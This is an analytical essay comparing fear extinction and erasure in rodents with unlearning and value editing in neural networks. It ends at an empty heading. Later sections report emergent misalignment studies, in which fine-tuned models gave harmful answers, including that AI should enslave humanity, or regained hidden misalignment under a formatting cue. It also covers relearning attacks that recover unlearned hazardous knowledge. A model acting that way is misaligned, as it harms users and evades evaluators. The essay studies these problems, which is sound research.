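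Even a reliable benefit would not show that the original fear had gone. Gradual extinction also reduces the return of fear, possibly because animals treat a gentle change as part of the old situation. A reminder followed by a pause might also change how the animal groups its experiences. Tagging the original fear cells and stimulating them after the treatment would test more directly whether the old memory survived.

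### Does a neural network have an unstable period?

Standard artificial neural networks have no counterpart to reconsolidation. A language model uses its weights to answer a question about a fact, but answering, even repeatedly, does not change the weights or make them easier to alter. Only training changes the weights, and an engineer can use it to change any of them at any time, however long ago the network learned the fact.

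Training a network involves something like retrieval. At each step, the network processes an example, and the gradient depends on which units were active and how wrong the output was. A weight that had no influence on the output gets no gradient from that example. In this limited sense, a network also has to use what it has learned, and produce an error, before training can correct it.

According to reconsolidation theory, an animal's brain must restabilize a memory after retrieving it, and a drug that blocks this process causes the memory to be lost. Briefly exposing an artificial neural network to a cue does not put its memory at the same risk, because its stored weights do not change with time and so do not need to be restabilized.

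The nearest thing to an aftereffect is in the procedure that updates the weights. Adam, the version of gradient descent that Luo and colleagues used, keeps a running average of recent gradients, so each example keeps influencing the updates for a short time. At a common setting, this influence shrinks by 10% per step and falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 steps. This average only carries the last few corrections forward and does not make old learning easier to remove. The fast weights in Hinton and Plaut's network are also short-lived, but the slow weights stay the same as they fade.

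An engineer could build an unstable period into a network, for example by temporarily raising the learning rate on the weights that contributed most to a recent answer. This would imitate the timing of reconsolidation but perhaps not its selectivity, which is its most useful feature. In Nader's experiment, the drug disrupted the fear memory only if the rat had just recalled it. In a network, making the weights behind one answer easier to change would also make everything else that depends on them vulnerable to disruption.

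## Removal that lasts: the evidence for erasure

*Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists renewal, spontaneous recovery and reinstatement as the tests of whether a fear has been erased. A memory that still exists but is inaccessible would pass all three, so a strong case for erasure also needs tests using direct stimulation and retraining. Even the best animal experiments leave out at least one of these tests.

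### Killing the cells that hold a fear

In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues killed amygdala cells that a fear memory depended on. To do this, they had to influence which cells would become part of the memory. Any one fear memory involves only some neurons in the lateral amygdala, and those with more CREB, a protein that helps switch on genes, are more likely to be included. In *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (2013), Kim, Kwon and colleagues report that neurons with extra CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbors to become active during fear learning or recall.

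Before training, Han and colleagues injected a virus that gave some of these neurons extra CREB and an enzyme that switched on a receptor for diphtheria toxin. Mice normally lack a working version of this receptor, so the toxin would later kill only those cells. After the mice learned to fear a tone, the toxin killed fewer than 15% of the neurons in the lateral amygdala, and the mice then froze little at the tone. In other mice, the virus carried the enzyme but no extra CREB, so the toxin killed a similar number of neurons with no special role in the memory, and these mice still feared the tone.

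The mice's fear of the tone was still low 12 days after they received the toxin, with no renewal or spontaneous recovery. Mice lost their fear whether or not they had just heard the tone, so disrupted reconsolidation can't fully explain the loss, though diphtheria toxin blocks protein production and might have disrupted reconsolidation in the mice that had just heard it. Fears learned before the mice received the virus survived, and the mice could learn to fear the tone again.

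Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment that temporarily silenced CREB-rich cells instead of killing them. The mice showed much less fear while the cells were silent, and the effect was reversible. Low freezing therefore shows only that a mouse cannot express the memory without these cells. The case for permanent loss in Han's mice rests on the death of the cells, which must have destroyed whatever they had stored.

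Other parts of the trace may have survived, since a fear memory also involves cells elsewhere in the amygdala and in other brain regions. Retraining could reveal them, but Han and colleagues used it to check that the amygdala still worked. After retraining, the mice that had lost the memory froze as much as those that had kept it. But a single pairing of tone and shock can produce a strong fear, so faster relearning would be hard to detect. A better test would be to kill CREB-rich cells in two groups of mice, only one of which had learned the fear, and then train both with a weak shock. If the previously trained mice learned no faster, the case for complete erasure would be much stronger.

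### Resetting the connections from the tone

The relevant cells in Han's experiment were dead, so they could not be stimulated directly. Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018), in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, left the cells alive and tried to reset the connections between them.

The treatment combined anisomycin with tat-beclin, a peptide that triggers autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own components. *Autophagy enhances memory erasure through synaptic destabilization* (2018) reports that triggering autophagy made memories easier to destabilize after a reminder. In one experiment, this effect coincided with the breakdown of AMPA receptors, which synapses use to receive signals, in the cells that held the memory. If tat-beclin speeds up this breakdown and anisomycin stops the cells from replacing the receptors, the two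 together should weaken a memory more than anisomycin alone.

The mice heard a tone with a shock while the researchers tagged active cells in the auditory cortex and the thalamus. Fibers from these cells carry signals about the tone to the lateral amygdala. The mice later heard the tone again and immediately received an infusion into the lateral amygdala. The researchers then tested them with the tone and with light that activated the tagged fibers. JST (2018), the Japanese agency that funded the work, summarizes the results:

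| Infusion after the reminder | Fear of the tone | Fear when light activated the fibers |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Intact | Yes |
| Anisomycin | Partly lost | Yes |
| Anisomycin and tat-beclin | Lost | No |

The result for anisomycin alone matches the silent engrams that Tonegawa's laboratory could reactivate with light. After the combined treatment, light on the same fibers had no effect, so the problem was not just that the tone failed to activate them. Recordings also indicated that the connections had returned to their earlier strength.

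In a further experiment with ten mice in each group, Abdou and colleagues tagged cells in the lateral amygdala itself. They activated these cells with light at two frequencies, repeated the test much later, and concluded that the cells no longer stored the memory. This is surprising if the treatment reset only the synapses that carry the tone signal, because activating the amygdala cells directly should bypass those synapses and still cause fear. Some of the loss must therefore be in the amygdala or beyond it.

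The treatment was also selective. When mice learned to fear two tones five hours apart, the two memories used many of the same amygdala cells but different cells in the auditory cortex. Giving the combined treatment after a reminder of one tone removed the fear of that tone but not of the other. The researchers got the same selective loss without drugs by using slow pulses of light to weaken the synapses for one tone. If the treatment also damages connections beyond the inputs, it is unclear how the shared amygdala cells could still produce fear of the second tone. Stimulating those cells after removing one memory would help resolve this.

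Weakened synapses can also recover. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadegh Nabavi and others in which rats learned to associate a shock with light that activated the inputs carrying sound to the amygdala. One pattern of light then weakened these synapses and removed the fear, and another strengthened them and restored it. Schaeffer (2021), in notes on Abdou's paper, reports that strengthening the tagged inputs also restored fear after the complete amnesia.

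Such a recovery would not prove that the mouse had kept the memory. The tags mark which cells were active, so strengthening only the tagged connections might create the fear again. To check for this, researchers can compare these mice with others in which they tagged the same kind of cells while the tone played without a shock. If the light makes those mice fear the tone too, the recovery is not evidence that any of the memory survived the drugs.

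Abdou's result is the best evidence that a treatment can remove a fear from living cells, because the treatment passed the test that anisomycin alone had failed. JST goes too far in calling it "total erasure". The experiment did not include retraining with shocks, so nobody knows whether the mice would have relearned faster than untrained ones. Many laboratories have struggled to produce any amnesia by giving anisomycin after a reminder, so independent replication matters more than usual.

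### Restraint after extinction

More recently, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) claimed to have erased a fear memory without toxins or drugs. In *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells*, they trained mice to fear a tone and then gave them three daily sessions of extinction. Immediately after each session, some of the mice spent six hours confined in a small plastic tube with air holes. The idea was that extinction would make the fear memory unstable and the stress of restraint would disrupt it before it became stable again.

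The day after the last session, the mice received three reminder shocks. A day later, they heard the tone in a different box from the one used for extinction. The 12 restrained mice froze less than 12 others that had undergone extinction without restraint. The tone also reactivated fewer of the basolateral amygdala cells that had been active during conditioning, and produced a weaker response in those cells.

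Li and colleagues then activated these cells with light. They had first found that the light caused as much freezing in mice that had undergone ordinary extinction as in mice that had not. This shows that extinction can leave the cells able to produce fear. But with the light on, restrained mice froze much less than mice that had undergone extinction alone.

But they still froze more with the light on than with it off (P = 0.0068, 12 mice). This was probably not a general effect of stimulating the amygdala, because in another experiment, activating cells tagged during a different stressful experience, defeat by another mouse, did not increase freezing. Li and colleagues treat freezing under the light as a measure of the fear memory stored in the cells. By that measure, some of the memory remained, so "eradicates" overstates the result.

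The part that disappeared may not have been erased either. The animals were restrained just after extinction, when the extinction memory was also forming, and Li and colleagues note that brief stress can improve learning that depends on the amygdala. The treatment might therefore have strengthened the extinction memory instead of weakening the original fear. A stronger extinction memory could reduce freezing under the light as well as at the tone. Silencing the cells that store the extinction memory would help distinguish the two possibilities, because fear should return if those cells had been suppressing it.

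Restraint activated the locus coeruleus, a small region in the brainstem, and raised dopamine around the tagged amygdala cells. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor, D2, in the amygdala removed the benefit, while infusing dopamine there after extinction produced a similar one. This is good evidence that dopamine contributes to the effect. Li and colleagues propose that it also weakens the synapses that hold the fear, but reduced activity in the cells is not a direct measure of synaptic strength, so the proposed mechanism does not settle whether the fear was erased.

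The main experiments also tested fear only two days after the last restraint and did not retrain the mice. Gradual extinction looked worse than standard extinction after a day but better after a month, so a test after a short delay does not reliably show whether removal lasts. The results are evidence of reduced relapse and of some effect on the original fear cells. Partial erasure could explain them, but stronger suppression explains them at least as well.

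### Images that return without being retaught

If a neural network is small enough to retrain from scratch, researchers can make a good control for it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues' *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) uses as its control a second image classifier that was never trained on the forget set.

The researchers trained small networks on 50,000 images from ten classes, such as airplanes and ships, then used several existing methods to make the networks unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network can classify a typical airplane correctly without having seen that particular picture, so its accuracy on typical pictures would stay high even if it had no memory of them.

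After unlearning, accuracy on the unusual pictures was near 50%, about the same as in the control. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned networks and the control on the retain set, which contained none of these pictures. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% in several of the unlearned networks but stayed near 50% in the control. Since the retain set had not taught the control to recognize these airplanes, the unlearned networks that recovered must have kept information about them. The same thing happened when the researchers unlearned unusual pictures from all ten classes.

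This resembles free-lunch learning. Unlearning had moved the network's weights only a short way from values that worked for both sets of images, and fine-tuning on the retain set apparently moved them back. Fine-tuning on new images of the same kinds had a slightly weaker effect, so part of the recovery depended on images the network had seen before.

Rounding the weights did not restore the forgotten pictures, although it can restore text that a language model has unlearned. A network can therefore show no recovery after rounding and still recover everything after a little training on other material.

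### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict which networks recovered. One candidate was the distance between the original and unlearned weights:

distance = √[sum of (unlearned weight − original weight)²]

If two weights change by 3 and 4 and the rest stay the same, the weights have moved a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5. Networks easily recovered the removed behavior after methods that moved the weights only a short distance, and recovery was generally harder after methods that moved them further.

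The other candidate, linear mode connectivity, concerns what lies between the two networks. The researchers mixed their weights in different proportions:

mixed weights = (1 − m) × original weights + m × unlearned weights

At m = 0 this gives the original network, at m = 1 the unlearned one, and at m = 0.5 the point halfway between them. If accuracy stays high for every value of m, the networks are linearly connected. If it drops in the middle, a barrier of high loss separates them. Such a barrier separated the control from the original network, even though both had started training from the same random weights. There was usually no barrier between vulnerable unlearned networks and the original, so fine-tuning could return them to the original solution without first making them worse.

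These findings led to a simple method, Weight Distortion, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains the network on the retain set to repair the damage. A network like the main one in these experiments has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves it a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66. Another method adds a term to the loss that directly rewards distance from the original weights. Networks treated with either method resisted relearning far better than those treated with earlier methods. A method that created a large barrier but moved the weights less was not as effective, which suggests that distance predicts resistance to relearning better than barrier size does.

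The success of random noise fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a steady push first suppresses the output, and accumulated noise then gradually erodes the representations. Weight Distortion adds the noise all at once, then relies on the retain set to restore the abilities the network should keep.

However, a large distance between the old and new weights, and even a barrier between them, can occur with the memory fully intact. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and an engineer swaps them along with all their connections. The weights may now be far from their old values, but the network gives exactly the same answers. The halfway point between the two versions averages the two units together, which can ruin performance and create a barrier. Distance and barriers are still useful warnings about methods that fine-tune a network from its original weights, but the evidence of removal has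 to come from the relearning test.

The same experiments also tested an earlier defense called TAR, which trains a network against simulated attempts at relearning. TAR had worked in language models, but it added no protection to these image classifiers.

### Changes that relearning reaches slowly

Distance measures only how much the weights change. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the direction of the change in a model's internal activity matters too. They recorded this activity on the forget set and split it into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

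Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The small changes along minor components were more likely to last. A simplified model of training gives the following relation:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance along a component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If the exponent c × σ² × T is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses about 95% of the change. For a component with one hundredth of that variance, the exponent is 0.03 and relearning reverses about 3%.

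Many examples share the dominant components, so retraining on one fact also shifts the activity for others, much like the shared shift Palit and colleagues found. Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activity before calculating the unlearning loss, which directs the changes toward the minor components.

They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure. They took a model with eight billion weights that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and retrained it on 80% of the questions about that knowledge. The table shows the results for an unlearning method called MLP Breaking, which is meant to make the output of certain layers unrelated to what it was before. The last column is the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

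| Method | Correct after unlearning | Correct after retraining on other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | n/a | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| With SAM | 25.6% | 47.4% | 58.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

SAM, an earlier defense, searches for weights that can change slightly without undoing the unlearning. It helped here but made almost no difference with two other unlearning methods, where accuracy after retraining was 53.5% and 57.7%. CIR removes dominant components from the weight updates, while MCU removes them from the loss. CIR produced most of the improvement in the table, and MCU lowered recovery further.

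A final score of 31.6% is weaker evidence of erasure than its closeness to the 25% expected from guessing suggests. The equation predicts only slow recovery. Because minor components have less in common across examples, unlearning along them may also hide each fact separately, a case that Deeb and Roger warned their test could miss. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker could not reliably reverse the changes even with unlimited retraining on other facts. If so, the method would be a good defense against this attack, but another technique might still read the facts from the model's internal activity.

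### Starting again from fresh weights

Removing information from existing weights is difficult because nobody knows everywhere it is stored. An alternative is to replace the weights. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does this gradually by repeatedly averaging the trained weights with random ones. If the current weights make up 90% of each average, about 12% of the original contribution remains after 20 rounds (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Enough rounds would turn the network into an untrained one, so the method must also restore the abilities that engineers want to keep.

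Lee and colleagues went further and started a new network from random weights. They trained their original model on English and Korean, made it unlearn Korean, and then used distillation, training the new "student" network to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. The student behaved like the unlearned model but relearned Korean substantially more slowly. The same approach worked for multiplication and division. For each unlearning method, the researchers showed the relearning curve least favorable to it among those they had found, which makes the improvement more convincing.

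The student never receives the old weights, where traces of the ability could remain, so only information in the unlearned model's outputs can reach it. This doesn't guarantee erasure, because the unlearned model's predictions for English text might still reflect some of its Korean, for example in how it continues a sentence with a Korean name. The student could learn a little from such traces, so researchers still need to compare it with the English-only model.

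Leaving the material out of pretraining avoids the problem of hidden traces. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. If the filter works perfectly, the model has no old trace to recover, and a model later fine-tuned on the missing material is learning it for the first time.

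Filtering therefore produces the kind of control model that unlearning research needs, but it does not show that a trace can be erased. It also does not make later learning slow. A model that has never seen a hazardous document will probably still learn hazardous biology faster if it knows a lot of ordinary biology than if it knows none. No erasure method can be expected to slow relearning more than filtering does unless it also removes the ordinary biology or makes the network harder to train.

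### What removal costs

The best-supported methods of removal tend to need the most preparation. Han and colleagues had to inject their virus before the mice learned the fear, so the method could not treat a fear that an animal already had. Engineers who filter training data likewise have to decide what a model should not know before they train it. To remove a document later, they have to filter again and repeat the training. They also have to find all the relevant documents, or the model will still learn part of what they meant to exclude. Filtering too broadly removes useful knowledge as well.

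Abdou's treatment needs less preparation because a reminder selects the memory after it has formed. The researchers used the light-sensitive tags only to test the result. But the drugs went directly into the amygdala, which makes the method unsuitable for ordinary therapy. Li's treatment needs no surgery, and the restrained mice performed normally on tests of movement, anxiety and object recognition. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that restraint has limited clinical use and see the dopamine circuit as a more promising target.

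Damage to other memories was surprisingly limited in the animal experiments. Han's mice kept an earlier fear after losing the cells, and Abdou's kept a fear that shared many cells with the lost one. But each experiment tested only a few memories, so subtler losses could have gone unnoticed. Engineers can test a network much more thoroughly, which makes damage to its other abilities easier to see. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, the methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest accuracy on new images. Their methods also need access to the retain set, because the network has to relearn whatever the noise or added distance has damaged.

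Xiao and colleagues' best result shows that resistance does not always require such a loss. Their model's score on general knowledge fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but the evidence that their method erased anything is also weaker. Distillation provides a better reason to think that hidden traces are gone, but it requires training another network. Unlike filtering, it lets engineers choose what to remove after they have trained the first network.

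## From fears and facts to values: does the argument carry over?

The experiments so far have mostly been about fears, facts, images and languages. Value editing targets something else, namely what an agent seeks or avoids. Someone who concludes from these experiments that edited values will tend to return needs four premises:

1. In both brains and artificial neural networks, training against a behavior usually leaves a trace of the original learning.
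2. It does so for a common reason, which is that opposing a response takes less change than rewriting what supports it.
3. Agents store learned values in the same way as the fears, facts and rules in the experiments.
4. Value editing uses the same kinds of training as the experiments did.

If all of these hold, the conditions that bring back a fear or a fact should bring back a value too.

### What extinction leaves behind

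The best-supported premise is that a trace of the suppressed learning usually remains. Rats show renewal without further shocks, and language models recover unlearned facts when researchers retrain them on other facts. Exceptions include the French in Luo and colleagues' bilingual model, which had almost disappeared after 1,000 steps of training on English.

How much of a learned fear survives in a brain depends on which connections researchers examine. In Nabavi's experiment, researchers removed a fear by weakening the synapses that carry sound signals to the amygdala, then restored it by strengthening them. According to *Memory Trace for Fear Extinction*, the same strengthening did not restore the fear after ordinary extinction, so extinction must have done something other than weaken these synapses. In another experiment, the synapses for a feared tone stayed strong after extinction.

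Other researchers labeled individual connections from auditory cortex cells that had been active during conditioning, and found signs of reversal. The dendritic spines at these connections grew after conditioning, shrank after extinction, and recovered when the animals learned the fear again. In mice, extinguishing an old fear of a place also weakened connections between engram cells in the prefrontal cortex.

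Extinction therefore probably weakens some of the original connections and leaves others unchanged. The premise still holds, since it requires only that part of the original trace remain. But the learned behavior should return more weakly if extinction removes more of that trace, and none of these experiments shows how much it removes.

### Does opposing a response take less change?

There is good evidence that the argument carries over in networks. In Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar, the time needed to learn a level of rules during pretraining grew roughly as m^(ℓ+1), where m is the number of rules for each symbol and ℓ is the level. With six rules, the top level should take 6⁵ ÷ 6² = 216 times as long to learn as the bottom one. By their formula for fine-tuning, the top level takes only about five times as long to suppress as the bottom one. They think this is mainly because fine-tuning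 can use existing representations instead of building them.

Gradient descent fits the output to the new data while barely changing the representations, even though it does not search for the smallest possible change.

The brain seems to oppose a fear differently. *Memory Trace for Fear Extinction* reports that some amygdala neurons responded more to the tone after conditioning and others after extinction. The balance between the two groups switched rapidly when an animal's fear rose or fell. Extinction also remodeled inhibitory synapses, silencing some of the cells that had been active during conditioning. Hassell and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since reactivating one hippocampal ensemble brought fear back and reactivating another reduced it.

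Recruiting other cells and adding inhibition might take more change than weakening the original synapses, but nobody has measured how much change each requires. A better explanation for why the brain suppresses a fear instead of erasing it may be that danger can return, so an animal benefits from keeping the fear and learning where it does not apply. The benefit of gradual extinction supports this explanation, and the idea that the brain minimizes change does not by itself predict that benefit.

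The two systems differ in several other ways that matter for how a behavior returns:

| | Brain after extinction | Network after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What opposes the old response | Partly separate cells and new inhibition | Changes to weights that other behavior also uses |
| Effect of a new context | Often brings the response back | Depends on whether training tied the new behavior to a context |
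| Effect of time alone | Can bring the response back | None |
| Effect of using the memory | May make it unstable for a while | None |
| Ways to remove the opposition | Silencing a circuit | Rounding the weights, or undoing one direction of change |

If suppressed learning has survived in so many different systems, we should suspect that it can survive value editing too, whatever the reason in each case. But similar outcomes can have different causes, so the similarity isn't enough to predict what will bring a value back or what will make an edit last. The premise that suppressed learning survives for the same reason in every system is probably false as stated, and without it we can't infer from the argument that a remedy that works in rats will work in networks.

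### A response, an expectation and the worth of an outcome

When a rat has learned to press a lever for food, at least three things can change separately: its habit of pressing, its expectation of food, and how much the food is worth to it. Extinction mainly changes the expectation. Refusal training changes a response, and unlearning a fact removes something closer to an expectation. A value, in the sense that matters here, mostly concerns how much an outcome is worth to the animal or model.

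Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that a cue's worth to an animal can change without any of the training described so far. They taught 12 rats that when a metal lever slid into the cage with a certain sound, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would flow through a tube into their mouths. Sugar water followed a different lever, and nothing followed another. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

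The researchers then gave the rats injections that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever or the lever that predicted nothing. None of them had tasted the salt in their new state, so they could not have learned that it had become pleasant.

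Several days later, when the rats' sodium levels had recovered, their attraction to the lever had partly turned back into avoidance. They had not tasted the very salty solution since the test, but they could drink a weaker one in their cages, so they might have learned that salt was becoming less pleasant.

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a paper from 2009. For a cue that comes just before its outcome, it amounts to

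pull of the cue now = learned value + log κ

where κ stands for the animal's current state and equals 1 in the state where it learned. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1. If a lack of sodium raises κ to 20, the natural logarithm is about 3, and the pull becomes −1 + 3 = 2. The learned value is still −1, so the avoidance comes back when κ returns to 1. The change in κ has to be specific to salt, because the sugar lever did not gain from it.

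The rats stored the knowledge that the lever meant salt, and worked out how much they wanted the salt when they saw the lever. A value like this can disappear and return as the body changes, without a suppressed trace causing the return. For such values, the premise that agents store values as they store fears and facts is wrong.

Other values fit the premise better. Robinson and Berridge point out that in earlier experiments, rats that had learned an action to get salt did not perform it more when they first lacked sodium. They did so only after tasting the salt in that state. The value driving those actions seems to have come from past experience, so it took new experience to update it.

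Even a single learned cue can motivate behavior in several ways. *Drug memory reconsolidation*, a review of work on addiction, distinguishes a cue's power to act as a reward in itself, to attract an animal, and to spur the animal to actions that earn a reward. Treatments may affect some of these and not others. *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes rats that stopped approaching a cue for sugar when researchers combined a reminder with MK-801, a drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning. Propranolol did not have this effect. Both results were the same with a cue for alcohol.

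*Disrupting reconsolidation* (2018) raises the possibility that blocking reconsolidation only blunts a memory's emotional or motivational force instead of erasing the memory, so that an animal still knows what the cue predicts but cares less about it. That would change the value and leave the knowledge intact, which may be exactly what someone editing a value wants. A test that measures only whether the animal approaches the cue can't distinguish this from losing the prediction.

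### Two agents that stop seeking a reward

Imagine two agents that used to press a button for juice. The button stopped working for one of them in a blue room, and this discouraged agent learned that pressing it there is useless. The other, the indifferent agent, still believes that the button gives juice but no longer likes juice. Neither presses the button in the blue room, so an observer who sees only their behavior there will think they have changed in the same way.

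| Test | Discouraged agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Put the button in another room | Probably presses | Does not press |
| Offer a cup of juice | Drinks it | Leaves it |
| Show a new way to get juice | Uses it | Ignores it |
| Give free juice, then return to the button | May press again | Does not press |
| Offer a prize it does want for guessing whether the button works in the blue room | Guesses no | Guesses yes |

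The cup of juice is the simplest test, because drinking it does not depend on any belief about the button. The guessing game is also useful, because it reveals that belief regardless of any taste for juice.

Changing the room is a less conclusive test. If the discouraged agent has met a broken button in many rooms, it may not press in a new one either, even though it wants juice as much as ever. If the indifferent agent's dislike is recent, it may keep pressing out of habit until it tastes juice again, like the rats that had to taste salt before their actions changed. Both agents should therefore taste some juice before the button tests.

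The standard tests of relapse would miss most of this difference. *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory* lists four forms of relapse: renewal, reinstatement, spontaneous recovery and reacquisition, in which the cue is paired with the outcome again. In all four, the outcome still matters to the animal. If a test brings the response back, the agent was probably discouraged rather than indifferent, but if the test fails, the agent could be either indifferent or very thoroughly discouraged.

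Another test is to change the agent's own state. If the agent was indifferent to juice because it had drunk too much, it will want juice again when it is thirsty. Calling this relapse would be misleading, because wanting juice when thirsty and not when full may be a single value that never changed.

For a language model, the equivalent of the broken button is training that penalizes one way of getting a result. Suppose engineers train a model to stop flattering users. It may have stopped seeking their approval, or it may have learned only to avoid compliments. To find out, the engineers could give it another way to win approval, such as leaving out bad news, and see whether it does so. Asking the model about its goals is a weaker test, since training can change its answer as easily as it changed the flattery.

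### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Language models give more direct evidence about changes in broad conduct. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe models that became harmful in many ways after fine-tuning on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws. They call this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a summary in Japanese, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In some of these answers, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

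The training examples contained no such opinions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation. A model trained on ordinary text learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including bad ones. Training on bad code makes one of those characters more active, so the model also shows that character's other behavior. The researchers found a feature of the model's internal activity that responds to quotes from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it in misaligned models made them give fewer.

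If that is right, fine-tuning can change behavior far beyond the responses it trains, which makes it relevant to values. But it seems to do this by making an existing disposition more active. Even then, the model may not seek any outcome the way a rat seeks salt, and its answers to a fixed set of questions cannot settle whether it does.

In the same paper, brief retraining removed nearly all the misaligned answers. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of answers were misaligned in the model retrained on secure code, and 0.5% in the model retrained on correct health advice. But on a wider range of tests, some harmful behaviors had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice may have suppressed the broad misalignment while leaving more of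 the tendency to write insecure code, which had led to it.

Many other kinds of data also reduce misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sources of aligned data in one model, and most of the aligned sources reduced misalignment regardless of its cause. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that training on a narrow task realigns a model when it restores an ability that the harmful training had damaged. All three harmful datasets had damaged the model's ability to recognize its own writing, and practicing this realigned the model in each case. Practice at another task failed in the one case where the harmful training had not made the model worse at it.

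The reversal also looked lasting at first, but only because of a superficial property of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. It realigned within 40 examples of safe advice and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the realigned model became misaligned again, and the rapid realignment largely disappeared.

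Emergent misalignment was also among the behaviors that models relearned faster in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A longer first round of misaligned training made the misalignment return faster, even after benign training had brought the models back to about their original scores.

The closest match to renewal comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, who kept the questions the same and changed only the instructions around them. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. On the usual questions, the misalignment seemed to be gone. When they told the model to format its answers as Python code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. An unmodified model gave no misaligned answers. The effect is small, since 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers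 collected (100 to each of eight questions from each of three trained models).

The effect was much larger when the two kinds of data were mixed. With 20% insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned with the Python instruction. In the mixture, bad behavior always came with code and good behavior with conversation, so the model could learn to act differently in each context. A rat that receives shocks in one room but not in another can learn a similar distinction. When the two kinds of data came in separate rounds, the later training may have reduced the bad behavior more generally.

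These results have limits. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually avoided it. The misaligned conduct was also added recently, after much other training, so its quick removal does not show that an old value would be easy to remove. If anything, it suggests that old values are hard to remove, because the short round of harmful training was itself an edit, and the model's earlier conduct came back.

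### Other ways of changing a value

Engineers mostly change how language models behave with the kinds of fine-tuning used in the experiments. But Luo and colleagues studied only training on example text, and Huang and colleagues' theory applies to that kind of training with limited data. Engineers also use reinforcement learning, which may leave different traces. They can also act on a feature directly while the model runs, as the researchers did with the feature for dubious characters. This doesn't change any weights, so the old behavior should return as soon as they stop.

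Some therapists propose using reconsolidation to treat people. In *Erasing Problematic Emotional Learnings*, Bruce Ecker calls reconsolidation "the brain's innate mechanism for updating what was previously learned" and argues that psychotherapy can use it to remove the emotional learning behind a patient's problems. *Clinical Translation of Memory Reconsolidation Research* (2018) sets out the method, which relies on the patient's experience rather than drugs. That experience must first make the old learning unstable and then update it.

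Ecker defines erasure as the permanent disappearance of all effects of the old learning on behavior and state of mind. For a patient, that may be all that matters. But a memory would also have no effects while it was inaccessible, and a therapist can't know in advance that the disappearance is permanent. The proposal also covers more than changes in what a person values. A person who stops expecting rejection may start to seek company without valuing it more than before.

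Drug studies give the proposal limited support. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* describes an experiment in which people learned that several cues predicted a shock. They later took propranolol an hour before a reminder, which was either one of the cues or the shock itself. Taking it before the shock impaired fear of several cues at once. This is closer to value editing than most such work, because it starts from the outcome. But the two groups had only 15 and 17 people, and both took the drug, so comparing them tests the effect of the reminder, not the drug.

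*Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* shows why a placebo group matters. After propranolol, people feared the cue used as a reminder less than another cue that also predicted the shock. Comparison with the placebo group showed that this apparent success came from extra fear of the other cue and that the drug had not erased any fear.

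*Memory Reconsolidation Interference as an Emerging Treatment for Emotional Disorders* (Beckers and Kindt, 2017) presents the approach as promising but discusses its limitations. *Manipulating Human Memory Through Reconsolidation* says that ethical worries about altering memory should start from what current research can do. Therapists currently have no reliable way to change what someone values by blocking reconsolidation.

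### Predictions for value editing

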